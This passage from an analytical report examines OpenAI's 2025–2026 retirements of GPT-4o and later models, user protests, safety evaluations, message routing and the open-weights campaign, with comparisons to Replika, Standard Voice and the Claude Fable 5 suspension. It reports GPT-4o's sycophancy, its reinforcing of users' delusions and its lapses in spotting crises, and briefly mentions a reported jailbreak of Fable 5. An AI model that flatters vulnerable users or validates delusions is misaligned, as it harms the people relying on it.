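The differences in empathy were small enough to be chance (p = 0.115). In the mental health scripts alone, the newer models scored slightly higher than GPT-4o. Keeman and Keeman concluded that empathy had not changed, and that users had noticed a shift in how the models handled danger and advice.

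The experiment doesn't support such a firm conclusion, mainly because it didn't compare the models that users were comparing. GPT-5-mini and o4-mini are both small models. OpenAI said that by January 2026 most ChatGPT usage had moved to GPT-5.2, which Keeman and Keeman did not test. They also used GPT-4o through the API, where the dated snapshots are all from 2024. Unless they used chatgpt-4o-latest, which they don't mention, they tested an older GPT-4o than the one people were mourning.

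Another problem is that Keeman and Keeman gave every model a system prompt telling it to be supportive and to "be warm". A model that is cold by default may behave warmly when told to, so the prompt could have removed the difference that users complained about. All three models also had a median empathy score of 9, which left little room for any of them to stand out.

The judge was EmpathyC, an automated product owned by the first author's company. Keeman and Keeman disclose this interest and acknowledge that no human experts checked the scores. Their definition of empathy covers tuning in to a person's feelings, acknowledging them and reflecting them back. Someone who missed GPT-4o's jokes, pet names or enthusiasm might call its successor cold even if it did all three well.

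Keeman and Keeman suggest that users felt a loss because GPT-4o was less consistent and people remembered its best moments. Its empathy scores varied slightly more than GPT-5-mini's (standard deviations of 0.73 and 0.63), but o4-mini's varied the most, at 0.81, and nobody campaigned to save it. Keeman and Keeman respond that o4-mini was mainly a model for developers, so ordinary users rarely saw its best moments. But OpenAI also offered o4-mini in ChatGPT, and retired it there on the same day as GPT-4o.

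The paper also wrongly describes the February 2026 retirement, which covered only ChatGPT, as the end of GPT-4o's API access. This error doesn't affect the scores.

OpenAI's decision to make GPT-5 warmer soon after its launch is better evidence for the users' claim. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe GPT-5 as less validating than GPT-4o, so it was colder to people who experienced validation as warmth. The complaint is probably accurate as a description of tone. Keeman and Keeman's results cast doubt only on the stronger claim that the new models had become worse at recognising what people felt.

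### Were they safer?

The case for OpenAI's claim is stronger, at least for recognising a crisis. In Keeman and Keeman's scripts, GPT-5-mini beat GPT-4o on crisis detection by a moderate margin. In random pairs of conversations, one from each model, GPT-5-mini's would score higher 36 percentage points more often than lower.

The gaps between the models were much larger at particular moments than on average. In one script, a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm confides in the model. GPT-4o averaged 3.6 for crisis detection in the second and third answers, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. In the script about a retiree becoming dependent on the chatbot, GPT-4o's score dropped from 10 to 4 by the eighth answer, while GPT-5-mini's stayed near 10. Each comparison is based on five runs of one script, so the exact scores mean little. However, GPT-4o's lapses are consistent with what OpenAI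 had already admitted about the model.

Advice safety, by contrast, fell. In the panic attack script, GPT-4o scored 9.68 and GPT-5-mini 7.64. Whether that makes the newer model more dangerous depends partly on what people want from it. The scoring penalised models for giving advice better left to professionals, and GPT-4o tended to tell people to see a doctor. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist whose team compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o for Common Sense Media, praised GPT-5 for tailoring its recommendations to the user's symptoms instead of giving a generic suggestion to call a crisis line.

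OpenAI's own comparison used human judges and the actual ChatGPT model. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 answers to difficult conversations and compared GPT-4o with the version of GPT-5 that OpenAI released on 3 October 2025. They found fewer undesirable answers from GPT-5 in every category:

- 39 percent fewer in conversations about psychosis, mania and similar conditions.
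- 52 percent fewer in conversations about suicide and self-harm.
- 42 percent fewer in conversations showing emotional reliance on the chatbot.

The clinicians agreed with one another 71 to 77 percent of the time, so how to rate an answer was often a matter of judgement. OpenAI gave only relative reductions in the failure rate, which don't show how many bad answers remained. Halving the rate would leave one bad answer in five if it had been 40 percent, but one in a hundred if it had been 2 percent.

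These results apply to the October model, which came out two months after OpenAI first tried to retire GPT-4o. The GPT-5 that people were using in August did much worse on two new sets of hard conversations, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). Between the 15 August version and the October one, the share of acceptable answers rose from 50.7 to 97.6 percent for emotional reliance and from 27.3 to 92.6 percent for mental health. The low August scores are partly explained by how OpenAI built the tests, which focus on cases that its existing models handled badly. OpenAI did not report a score for GPT-4o.

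In late August, OpenAI said that GPT-5 gave over 25 percent fewer poor answers than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. GPT-5 was therefore probably somewhat safer than GPT-4o at launch, and clearly safer by October. But users who switched in mid-August were still moving to a model that often failed OpenAI's hardest tests.

Outside researchers broadly agree with OpenAI that GPT-5 is an improvement. The MIT lab that had run the earlier trial found that GPT-5 did significantly better in simulated mental health crises, although it still responded poorly to people who felt addicted to chatbots. But eWeek's *Experts Sound Alarm as ChatGPT-5 Reinforces Delusions, Study Finds* reported on a study in which GPT-5 still reinforced delusions, the problem that had made GPT-4o notorious.

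Long conversations remain the hardest to judge. Keeman and Keeman's scripts ended after ten messages, while some people the Times interviewed or wrote about had talked to ChatGPT for weeks. Vasan said that GPT-5 still couldn't detect harmful patterns across many exchanges. Later that October, OpenAI reported that its newest models were more than 95 percent reliable in long conversations it had chosen for their difficulty.

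## Why did the February 2026 retirement hold when the first one failed?

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for the second time on 13 February 2026. Keep4o supporters posted even more than in August, but OpenAI did not bring the model back. By then few people still used it, Altman had said publicly that it harmed some users, families were suing the company, and staff had expected a protest. These changes all happened in the six months after the reinstatement, so it is hard to tell how much each one mattered.

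### The routing dispute of September 2025

On 2 September 2025, less than a month after GPT-4o returned, OpenAI announced that people who selected it would not always get it. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), the company said it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those where a user shows signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model "regardless of which model a person first selected". OpenAI had trained its reasoning models to think through its safety guidelines before answering, and in its tests they followed those guidelines more consistently.

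By late September, people who had picked GPT-4o had noticed that some of the answers came from another model. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, Turley confirmed the switches and said they applied to single messages on "sensitive and emotional topics". The Decoder pointed out that this category was much broader than acute distress. A person grieving for a parent might trigger the switch without being in any danger.

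Paying users were furious, and one quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* complained of "silent overrides" and called the model picker "basically UI theater". Users could not turn the routing off, and ChatGPT only told them it had switched models if they asked. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese report on the campaign, describes a new petition asking OpenAI to stop passing off other models as GPT-4o, but OpenAI kept the routing.

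Routing let OpenAI keep offering GPT-4o while keeping it out of some risky conversations. But it could only help when the system recognised a conversation as sensitive, and it worked one message at a time, whereas some of the worst known cases had developed over weeks. OpenAI has not published how often the router rerouted messages or how many dangerous conversations it missed.

### What Altman said in October

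On 28 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) held a livestream in which Altman and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki answered the questions that viewers had voted for most. One viewer asked whether adults could keep GPT-4o permanently. Altman said OpenAI had "no plans to sunset 4o", but would not promise to keep it "till the heat death of the universe". He added that OpenAI did not think the model was healthy for minors. So many questions were about GPT-4o that he eventually skipped some to get to other subjects.

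Altman also said the routing was meant to let people keep using GPT-4o while moving them to another model in situations where its behaviour was "really harmful". He said people in a fragile psychiatric state could get worse while using a model like GPT-4o, though most adults could use it without trouble. He admitted OpenAI had handled the routing badly. But when a viewer proposed a liability waiver, he replied that OpenAI would not do "the equivalent of selling heroin" even for someone who signed one.

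Altman promised much more freedom to adults who verified their age, and said an "adult mode" was due in December. A GPT-4o user could reasonably have concluded that the model would stay for now and that OpenAI would loosen the restrictions once it could tell adults from children. When OpenAI announced the retirement three months later, it had introduced age prediction in most markets but was still working on the adult version of ChatGPT, and it withdrew GPT-4o before delivering the promised freedom.

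On 6 November a member of OpenAI's technical staff who posts as "roon" called GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model" and hoped it would die soon. Wu records the post, which roon later deleted. This was one person's opinion, but it offered a safety argument for withdrawing the model, which neither Altman nor Turley had made in August.

### Building a warmer replacement

OpenAI spent the autumn trying to make its newer models more appealing to people who preferred GPT-4o. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025), published on 12 November, described the new default model as warmer and said users had told the company that AI should be "enjoyable to talk to". GPT-5.2 followed, and some users soon complained about its tone. Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* reported that OpenAI added settings for warmth, enthusiasm and emoji on 19 December.

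These settings changed a model's tone, which was only part of what GPT-4o's users missed. In February 2026, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that they also objected to GPT-5.2's extra guardrails, which discouraged the kind of relationship they had formed with the older model. Even with the warmth turned up, the model could refuse to act as a user's partner.

OpenAI also said more about how it would retire models. It gave paying subscribers three months to compare GPT-5 with GPT-5.1 and promised to announce future retirement periods "clearly and with plenty of advance notice", according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI reboots ChatGPT experience with GPT-5.1 after mixed reviews of GPT-5*. The three-month limit did not apply to GPT-4o.

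Later that month, OpenAI told developers that chatgpt-4o-latest, the API name for the version of GPT-4o used in ChatGPT, would stop working in February. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reported that the company had not announced a schedule for removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and a spokesperson stressed that the date applied only to the API. OpenAI may already have been considering that removal, but nothing public confirms it.

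### The announcement and the reasons behind it

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini from ChatGPT on 13 February, the same day as GPT-5. It gave a separate explanation only for GPT-4o. The company said it was retiring the model now because newer models had the improvements users had asked for, and because only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It acknowledged that some people would find the loss frustrating but did not mention the model harming anyone.

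People briefed on the decision gave the Wall Street Journal another reason, in the report carried by To Vima. They said OpenAI officials had said in internal meetings that they were scrapping GPT-4o partly because its potential for harm was hard to contain, and that they preferred to push users towards safer alternatives. The sources were anonymous, but their account fits what Altman had said on the record in October. It also suggests that officials did not think the routing had solved the problem.

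The two explanations are compatible. Concern about harm gave OpenAI a reason to withdraw the model, and low use made withdrawal easier. OpenAI may have left the concern about harm out of its announcement to avoid helping the plaintiffs' lawyers. It may also have wanted to spare users' feelings, since the Journal reported that staff had worked on how to break the news respectfully.

OpenAI's decisions helped make the 0.1 percent figure so low. Free users could not choose GPT-4o, and a petition launched on 2 February complained that ChatGPT had been switching people to GPT-5 for months, so that anyone who wanted GPT-4o had to switch back by hand. The figure is therefore a better guide to how many people OpenAI would upset by removing GPT-4o than to how many would have chosen it if it had been as easy to reach as GPT-5.2.

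Business, Enterprise and education customers kept GPT-4o inside Custom GPTs until 3 April. This fits either explanation, because companies needed time to test their tools on another model, and people are less likely to confide in a Custom GPT built to draft contracts.

### Was 15 days plenty of notice?

Altman had put no number on his August promise of "plenty of notice", but OpenAI's other withdrawals offer some points of comparison.

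| What OpenAI planned to withdraw | Notice |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT | 15 days |
| Standard Voice Mode in ChatGPT | 30 days |
| GPT-4o in business customers' Custom GPTs | 64 days |
| chatgpt-4o-latest in the API | 91 days |
| GPT-5 in ChatGPT | About three months |

By any of these comparisons, 15 days was short. GPT-5 had been ChatGPT's default for three months when GPT-5.1 replaced it, yet its users got about six times as much warning as people who had relied on GPT-4o for well over a year. Nairametrics' *OpenAI to retire older ChatGPT models including GPT‑4o on February 13* (2026) mentioned Altman's assurance in its report on the announcement. OpenAI gave more notice than in August, when it gave none, but it did not keep Altman's promise as most people would understand it.

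Short notice can be justified if a model is hurting people, because a longer notice period keeps them exposed to it. OpenAI's API policy allows shorter notice for safety reasons. But OpenAI did not publicly make that argument for GPT-4o, and it had already kept the model available for three months after Altman described the harm. Jay Edelson, a lawyer for some of the plaintiffs, told the Journal that the company should have acted faster.

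### A louder protest

Users protested immediately. One subscriber quoted by Nairametrics, who had paid for both ChatGPT and the API, wrote, "Now, it's over," and complained that OpenAI had restricted GPT-4o so heavily that it flagged a conversation about Airbnb. Others thought it was cruel to retire the model the day before Valentine's Day, since some users considered themselves in a romantic relationship with it. When Altman appeared on the TBPN podcast on 6 February, a host told him that thousands of messages about GPT-4o were arriving in the chat. Altman did not address the retirement directly, but said that relationships with chatbots were "no longer an abstract concept".

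More than 20,000 people had signed over half a dozen petitions by the time of the Journal's report. That total overstates the new protest, because the main petition on Change.org began in April 2025, four months before the first removal. 量子位 reports that supporters revived it after the January announcement and that its signatures passed 20,000. The petition had 23,930 signatures by 11 October 2026.

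In Wu's data, posts under the Keep4o hashtag peaked around the February retirement, at a higher level than in August. Posting stayed high for some time and then declined gradually. The higher peak could mean that more people were protesting, or that a similar number were posting more often. Wu doesn't report how many accounts were active each month.

The comparison also probably understates the August backlash. The hashtag was new then, and many angry users complained on Reddit or without a hashtag. Wu could collect only posts that were still available, and people had had longer to delete the ones from August. But even if the two peaks were about equal, the amount of posting can't explain why OpenAI gave in to the first and not the second.

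On 28 February, two weeks after the retirement, just over thirty people held a vigil outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco. They brought hundreds of paper cranes and displayed messages from users about how GPT-4o had helped them, but OpenAI did not bring the model back.

### What had changed since August

| | August 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | None | 15 days |
| Share of users affected | Nearly all, since GPT-4o was the default | 0.1% chose it each day |
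| Who had access beforehand | Everyone | Paying users |
| Who kept access in ChatGPT | Pro, Team, Enterprise and Edu customers | Business, Enterprise and Edu customers, only in Custom GPTs, until 3 April |
| Substitute | GPT-5, with a faulty router on launch day and a cooler tone | GPT-5.2, with settings for warmth and enthusiasm |
| Legal exposure | Families' lawsuits only beginning | At least a dozen lawsuits, which a California judge coordinated on 3 February |
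| API access | All versions continued | Dated 2024 versions continued; chatgpt-4o-latest ended four days later |
| Outcome | OpenAI promised reinstatement within about a day | No reinstatement |

The fall in the number of GPT-4o users probably mattered a great deal. In August OpenAI changed the default for hundreds of millions of people overnight and faced several kinds of complaint at once. By February most users had stopped using GPT-4o, and those who remained were mainly people who cared about that model in particular. They were more committed, but OpenAI could more easily wait for their protests to fade.

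They also brought in little revenue. If all 114,000 to 800,000 people who chose GPT-4o daily had cancelled $20-a-month plans, OpenAI would have lost about $2.3 million to $16 million a month. The loss would have been larger if many were on the $200 plan, but few companies with about $1.4 trillion in infrastructure commitments, the figure Altman gave in October, would reverse a decision to avoid it. In August, by contrast, OpenAI had little idea how many of its Plus subscribers might leave.

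OpenAI was also much less surprised. It had learned from the August protest how much some people cared about GPT-4o, and in January it expected some users to be upset and prepared for it. A company is less likely to change its mind over complaints it has already planned for, even if they are louder.

Concern about harm would have made a second reversal harder to defend. When OpenAI brought GPT-4o back in August, it had to give up only a simpler menu. Doing so again in February would have meant restoring a model that OpenAI's chief executive had said was harming some users, while families were suing over deaths. Any new case after that would have been even more damaging. Lawyers suing OpenAI claimed credit for pushing it to act, but they had an interest in saying so, and no one has published evidence of how much the lawsuits influenced the decision.

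OpenAI had a better substitute for GPT-4o by February, but this is a weaker explanation for why the protest failed. The substitute probably helped persuade casual users to leave GPT-4o before then, so the retirement upset fewer people. But the people still protesting were those who did not accept GPT-5.2 as a replacement. According to its help page, OpenAI also withdrew GPT-5.1 on 11 March 2026. That was the first model it had made warmer in response to their complaints, and anyone who had reluctantly settled on it lost a second model within a month.

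Notice may have made the removal look fairer, but 15 days did little for people who wanted to keep the model indefinitely. API access explains even less of why the retirement held, because developers could still call some version of GPT-4o after both removals, and in February the version most like the one in ChatGPT was about to disappear. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that some users tried to build copies of their companion through the API, but this required time and technical skill.

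OpenAI was still running GPT-4o for API customers and in Custom GPTs, so it could probably have restored the model to subscribers almost as easily as it had in August. Inability to reverse the retirement therefore doesn't explain why OpenAI held firm either.

Between the two removals, use of GPT-4o fell, its replacements improved, lawsuits multiplied and OpenAI gained experience. Each change made it easier or more attractive for OpenAI to hold firm, and two cases aren't enough to separate their effects. Low use and fear of further harm seem the most important, but either alone might have been enough. The February retirement is therefore weak evidence about what a developer would do if it discovered serious harm in a model that most of its users still relied on every day.

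### The last versions in the API

OpenAI has since continued to shut down GPT-4o for developers. The dates below come from its deprecations page and its record of earlier notices.

| GPT-4o version | Notice given | Shutdown | Length of notice | Recommended replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chatgpt-4o-latest | 18 November 2025 | 17 February 2026 | 91 days | gpt-5.1-chat-latest |
| May 2024 snapshot | 22 April 2026 | 23 October 2026 | 184 days | gpt-5.6-sol |
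| August and November 2024 snapshots | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 92 days | gpt-6-luna |

OpenAI's recommended replacement for chatgpt-4o-latest lasted only until 23 July 2026, so developers who switched to it had to move again about five months later. Several speech and transcription models with GPT-4o in their names will remain available after the text snapshots end, but the last of those on the schedule are due to end on 26 February 2027.

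The January shutdown breaks OpenAI's six-month rule more clearly than the ChatGPT retirement broke Altman's promise. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) notes that OpenAI gave no reason for the shorter notice. The last weeks of the notice period fall over Christmas and New Year. GPT-6 Luna, the recommended replacement, costs less per token (the small unit of text OpenAI charges for), but by default it reasons before answering, which can slow responses, raise the total cost and break older software. Developers who had fine-tuned GPT-4o will also have no OpenAI base model on which to repeat the work.

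Hardly anyone seems to have protested. On OpenAI's developer forum, a thread complaining that the shutdown came "without required notice" had 200 views and no replies by mid-November. Developers may have complained privately, and many had probably already left such old models. Still, the broken promise to developers drew much less public anger than the loss of a companion, even though the promise was written policy.

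### The campaign for open weights

Now that the model is gone from ChatGPT, some supporters have stopped asking OpenAI to run it and have asked for the weights so that they can run it themselves. The petition of 2 February asked OpenAI to release the model's weights and architecture for non-commercial research. By October it had only 472 signatures, about a fiftieth as many as the petition to keep GPT-4o in ChatGPT. Most people who wanted the model back presumably wanted to talk to it in an app, and to do that with the weights they would have needed suitable hardware or a company willing to host the model.

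In late July 2026 a coalition called opensource4o, led by an Austrian digital rights organisation, asked OpenAI to release the weights of GPT-4o's March 2025 version under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use. It argued that this would be safe because OpenAI had rated GPT-4o low risk for cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomy in its August 2024 safety document. If OpenAI was not ready to decide, the coalition wanted at least a public promise not to delete the weights.

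The safety argument is weak. OpenAI published those ratings more than six months before it released the March 2025 version, and they did not cover that version's best-known fault, sycophancy. If OpenAI published the model's weights, it could no longer route vulnerable users elsewhere, keep children away from the model or withdraw it again. Granting the request not to delete the weights would carry none of these risks, because OpenAI would still control who could use them.

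On 7 October a supporter who posts as BlueBeba published another proposal, for "archival" open weights. BlueBeba asked for only the finished model, not the training data, internal tools or training methods, and pointed out that OpenAI would no longer have to pay to run it. BlueBeba also complained that the company considered GPT-4o old enough to retire but too valuable to give away. The campaign was trending on X again that week as the shutdown of the original May 2024 snapshot approached.

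Altman came closest to encouraging the idea in the October 2025 livestream, when a viewer asked about releasing old models such as the original GPT-4, GPT-4o's predecessor. He said OpenAI might publish some of them one day as "museum artifacts", but that GPT-4 was big and not very good by current standards. He made no such offer for GPT-4o, and 量子位 reported on 11 October 2026 that the company had not responded to the campaign's requests.

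## Have other withdrawals met the same resistance?

Users have protested against several other withdrawals of AI products, some of them years before GPT-4o's, though the protest over GPT-4o was unusually large. In two cases the company at least partly gave way. The companion app Replika restored erotic role-play for existing users in 2023, and OpenAI postponed the end of a ChatGPT voice mode in September 2025. Users have also complained about OpenAI's retirements of newer models in 2026, but the company still removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on schedule.

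### Companion apps

Replika lets users create and talk to an AI companion. In February 2023 its maker, Luka, abruptly stopped the companions from engaging in erotic role-play. Many users were "distraught", according to earlier research that Lai summarises. One case study found that people experienced the change as the death of their companion, although it still answered them. They felt betrayed and debated the change as a moral question, including whether the user or the company should control the relationship.

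Some weeks later, in late March 2023, Luka reversed part of the decision. Its chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, announced that only people who had joined before 1 February could switch back to the earlier version of their companion. OpenAI, by contrast, restored GPT-4o only to paying users. Luka's cut-off date returned the old behaviour to the people who had lost it, while preventing new users from becoming attached to it.

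Replika is an imperfect comparison because companionship was its whole product. Subscribers who no longer recognised their companion had little reason to keep paying, but someone who missed GPT-4o might still need ChatGPT for help with spreadsheets. Luka, Replika's maker, therefore probably had more to lose relative to its size than OpenAI did.

Soulmate, another companion app, closed altogether in September 2023. *Deletion, departure, death* (2024), by the communication researcher Jaime Banks, examines its users' own accounts of the loss. Lai reports that they described the end of the relationship in the three ways named in the title, and that how they coped depended on what they thought the companion was: a person, an idea, a body of data, a platform or merely a function.

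People who thought the persona could exist elsewhere tried to "reincarnate" it on another service, while those who thought it belonged to that one app mourned it as a permanent death. The study is qualitative, so it shows the range of reactions but not how common each was.

Banks also found that deep attachment could form quickly, as people confided in a companion and built a shared history with it. A product's age is therefore only a rough guide to how much its users will mind losing it.

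### The voice mode that OpenAI kept for another 15 months

OpenAI temporarily reversed its plan to retire Standard Voice Mode. Standard was ChatGPT's original spoken interface and dated from 2023, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT users complain about losing Standard voice mode*. OpenAI had planned to end it on 9 September 2025, leaving only the faster and more expressive Advanced Voice.

The objections resembled those over GPT-4o. TechRadar's *OpenAI brings back Standard Voice Mode after ChatGPT users pushed back hard* quotes a user who had talked to a voice called Cove for more than a year and found it among the most comforting parts of ChatGPT. The user was "devastated" and complained that Advanced Voice sounded like a melodramatic stage actor.

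Others had built their work around the feature. In *Concern*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a Pro subscriber described connecting custom GPTs to a note-taking service, a database and accounting software, and running them by voice. The subscriber said that speaking suited the way their brain worked and was safer than typing while driving. The custom actions did not work in Advanced Voice, so the retirement would have broken this setup. The post shows instrumental dependency, with no sign of affection for the model.

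On the day Standard was due to end, OpenAI announced that it would remain available "while we address some of your feedback in Advanced Voice", and gave no new end date. A contributor to another forum thread, *Standard Voice retirement will break workflows for Pro users*, welcomed the news but warned that Standard was already unstable and would go eventually.

OpenAI set a new date on 10 November 2026. It plans to retire both Standard and Advanced on 11 December, giving 31 days' notice, and to move everyone to GPT-Live, a voice model it launched in July. According to InternetUA's *Мінус два режими* (2026), Advanced waits for the user to finish before answering, whereas GPT-Live listens and speaks at the same time, stays quiet while the user thinks, and passes hard questions to a text model without interrupting the conversation.

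InternetUA reports that certain business customers will keep the older modes for longer, including those using ChatGPT under FedRAMP, the US government's security standard for cloud services. Advanced will continue to handle live video and screen sharing, which GPT-Live can't yet do.

According to McNeal (2026) in *OpenAI is sunsetting ChatGPT Advanced and Standard voice next month*, OpenAI said that nearly everyone who uses voice in ChatGPT was already using GPT-Live, and that voice use had almost doubled since its release. In a service this big, the remaining users could still be a lot of people. OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-Live* that more than 150 million people used its voice features each week, including people who only dictate. If 50 million of them held spoken conversations (an invented number) and 99 percent of those had moved to GPT-Live, half a million would still be using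 the older modes.

The visible protest over Standard Voice seems much smaller than the one over GPT-4o. TechRadar's *‘I’m beyond disappointed because ChatGPT means a lot to me’* described a "small, but very vocal contingent" on Reddit. One of its organisers, a business owner who pays for ChatGPT Pro, runs a Reddit community for Standard Voice with more than 1,100 members. The main petition for GPT-4o had over 20,000 signatures. Joining a forum and signing a petition take different amounts of effort, but that probably doesn't account for such a wide gap.

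The same organiser's petition, *Keep ChatGPT Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Voices Permanent* (2026), tells supporters how to complain. It advises them to write about their work, accessibility, and whether they would cancel. It advises against focusing on ChatGPT as their romantic partner or only companion, claiming that they can't cope without a particular voice, or using threats of self-harm to persuade the company. The organiser reasons that OpenAI has publicly worried about emotional reliance, so such messages would turn a product decision into an argument about safety.

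This makes it harder to learn from protests why people object. If supporters follow the advice, their posts will mention attachment less and workflows more than they would have in August 2025, even if their feelings haven't changed. A researcher who counts the reasons in those posts could then underestimate attachment, and so could OpenAI if it relies on public complaints to judge how many users are emotionally dependent.

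### ChatGPT models that lasted less than six months

GPT-5.1, the warmer model released in November 2025, lasted only 119 days in ChatGPT. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 in December, it said paying users would keep GPT-5.1 for another three months. At least one paying user seems to have learned the retirement date much later, from a message that arrived shortly before they posted about it.

In *Please don't retire GPT-5.1 Thinking*, a long thread on OpenAI's forum, users gave different reasons for keeping the model. One complained that GPT-5.2 kept answering earlier messages, or messages that seemed to come from another conversation. Another used GPT-5.1 for storytelling and had tried and failed to get used to its replacement. A French-speaking user wrote that many people had moved to GPT-5.1 after losing GPT-4o, and that losing it too was painful.

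That last comment complicates any comparison based on how long a model was available. Someone who started talking to ChatGPT in 2024, lost GPT-4o in February and settled on GPT-5.1 had spent less than four months with the new model but had been talking to ChatGPT for nearly two years. Some of the attachment to GPT-5.1 may have carried over from GPT-4o.

One participant reported that users were planning a "March 11 cancellation day", when they would all cancel their paid plans. Nobody has published how many did. OpenAI removed all three versions of GPT-5.1 from ordinary chats and custom GPTs on March 11, though developers could still use it through the API. By then, according to its help page, OpenAI was moving old conversations to GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4, so the model that many of the protesters had compared with GPT-5.1 was no longer the newest.

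GPT-4.5 followed in June 2026. OpenAI had restored it only to Pro subscribers, so relatively few people had it to lose.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026 and set its removal from every ChatGPT plan and from Codex, its coding service, for 14 October. Дорошенко's *OpenAI відправляє GPT-5.5 «на пенсію» через пів року після релізу* (2026) reported the date about four weeks ahead, but OpenAI offered no legacy option for people who wanted to keep the model a little longer. 新智元's *永别了，GPT-5.5* (2026), a Chinese report published ten days before the removal date, called this a forced relocation. It was right about the lack of a legacy option, but its claim that there was no buffer period doesn't fit the earlier notice.

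Cost was another objection in the Chinese report. Newer models tend to use more tokens "thinking" before they answer, so customers who are happy with a cheaper older model may have to pay more for ability they don't need. People can dislike a retirement for this reason even if they have no preference about the model's personality.

OpenAI announced the removal of GPT-5.5 in 2026 with thanks and a saluting emoji. It had been similarly light-hearted at the GPT-5 launch in August 2025, when an employee demonstrated the new model by having it write a "eulogy" for the ones it was replacing, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI backtracks on plan to mothball old AI models after user outcry*. OpenAI backtracked in 2025 after users protested. In 2026, 新智元 described an immediate flood of comments, including one from someone who had briefly thought OpenAI was cancelling the $200 subscription, but did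 not mention the company reconsidering.

OpenAI suggested GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-6 Astra as a replacement. Users who chose Sol soon had to think about moving again, because by 24 November OpenAI had set a retirement date for GPT-5.6. In *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*, Blake (2026) reported that fans considered its successor, GPT-6.2, inferior, and quoted users calling the change "painful". Complaints have become a regular part of these retirements, and OpenAI can learn less from any one of them because some users will object whatever it does.

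### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including some of Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic cut off both models for everyone, presumably because it had no quick way to check every user's citizenship.

Lawfare, a legal news site, reported in October that the Commerce Department had used export controls to force the withdrawal and that the models returned on 1 July. They were therefore unavailable for 19 days.

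Officials cited national security. Anthropic said officials had given it verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak of Fable 5, a way around the model's safeguards. It called the technique narrow and said it might also work on other companies' models, such as GPT-5.5. Sherwood News, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the government had acted after talking to Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. Amazon researchers had reportedly evaded some of Fable 5's restrictions.

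Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, seems to have helped bring about the withdrawal. Anthropic worked to end it, sending technical staff to Washington to meet White House officials. GPT-4o users had pressed the developer to restore their model, but Anthropic was already trying to persuade the government, so angry subscribers could have done little to speed things up.

The suspension is also a poor test of dependence because Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public only days earlier, and Mythos 5 only to selected partners. Some customers may have rushed to use Fable 5, but few could have rebuilt a business around it or formed a long relationship with it. Most could presumably go back to whatever they had used the week before. The case does show that a developer can cut off a leading model worldwide almost immediately when the law requires it.

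### Why some protests succeeded

The table compares only cases where the service survived. It leaves out Soulmate, which closed completely, and GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.6, because too little is known about the notice given or the outcome.

| Withdrawal | Time available beforehand | Notice | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replika's erotic role-play, February 2023 | Years, for some users | None | Back within weeks for existing users |
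| GPT-4o, August 2025 | 15 months | None | Back within days for paying users |
| Standard Voice, planned for September 2025 | About two years | 30 days | Postponed |
| GPT-4o, February 2026 | 21 months | 15 days | No reversal |
| GPT-5.1, March 2026 | Four months | Three months | No reversal |
| GPT-5.5, October 2026 | Under six months | About four weeks | No known reversal |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Days | None | Back after 19 days, following a government order |
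| Standard and Advanced Voice, planned for December 2026 | About three years for Standard | 31 days | Due to end on 11 December |

Users won something back only where the product had been available for more than a year. OpenAI has since replaced its models so quickly that few people have time to grow used to one, which may have made retirements easier. But the February 2026 protest over GPT-4o failed, even though the model had been available for longer than when users won it back in August 2025.

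Attachment made some difference to whether a campaign formed, since nobody organised one for o4-mini, which left ChatGPT at the same time as GPT-4o. But people also protest when they aren't losing a companion. Lai mentions the Reddit "blackouts" and the #DeleteFacebook campaign, in which users objected to how companies ran their platforms. The driver who needed Standard Voice for accounting work also had a strong reason to complain. Attachment may matter more for how long a protest lasts. The GPT-4o campaign was still active eight months after the model left ChatGPT, long after someone with a broken workflow would have found another tool.

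Longer notice doesn't seem to have prevented protest or made it less likely to succeed. Users had a month's warning about Standard Voice in 2025 and complained before the deadline, so OpenAI could give in without having to restore anything. With GPT-5.1, the published withdrawal date let subscribers plan to cancel on the same day.

The outcomes fit better with how many people still used a product when the company tried to withdraw it. GPT-4o was the default in August 2025 but had few users left by January 2026. OpenAI has published no comparable figures for Standard Voice, but until August 2025 free users could use Advanced Voice for only a few minutes a day, so many who wanted longer conversations must have relied on Standard. By November 2026 almost everyone had moved to GPT-Live. In both cases OpenAI gave way when many people probably still depended on the old product, and waited until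 few did before trying again.

This pattern is based on two products from one company, and OpenAI had also improved the replacements by the second attempt. The cases came to attention largely because people complained loudly enough for journalists to notice. Including retirements that nobody minded would make GPT-4o look more exceptional.

None of these cases involves a developer withdrawing a long-established, widely used model because it had crossed a safety threshold. OpenAI's April 2025 rollback responded to unsafe behaviour, but the update it removed was only days old. Fable 5 was almost as new, and the government forced Anthropic to withdraw it. GPT-4o was well established when OpenAI retired it in 2026, but it was no longer widely used, and OpenAI did not say it had crossed a safety threshold.

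## Could user backlash stop a developer from pulling an unsafe model?

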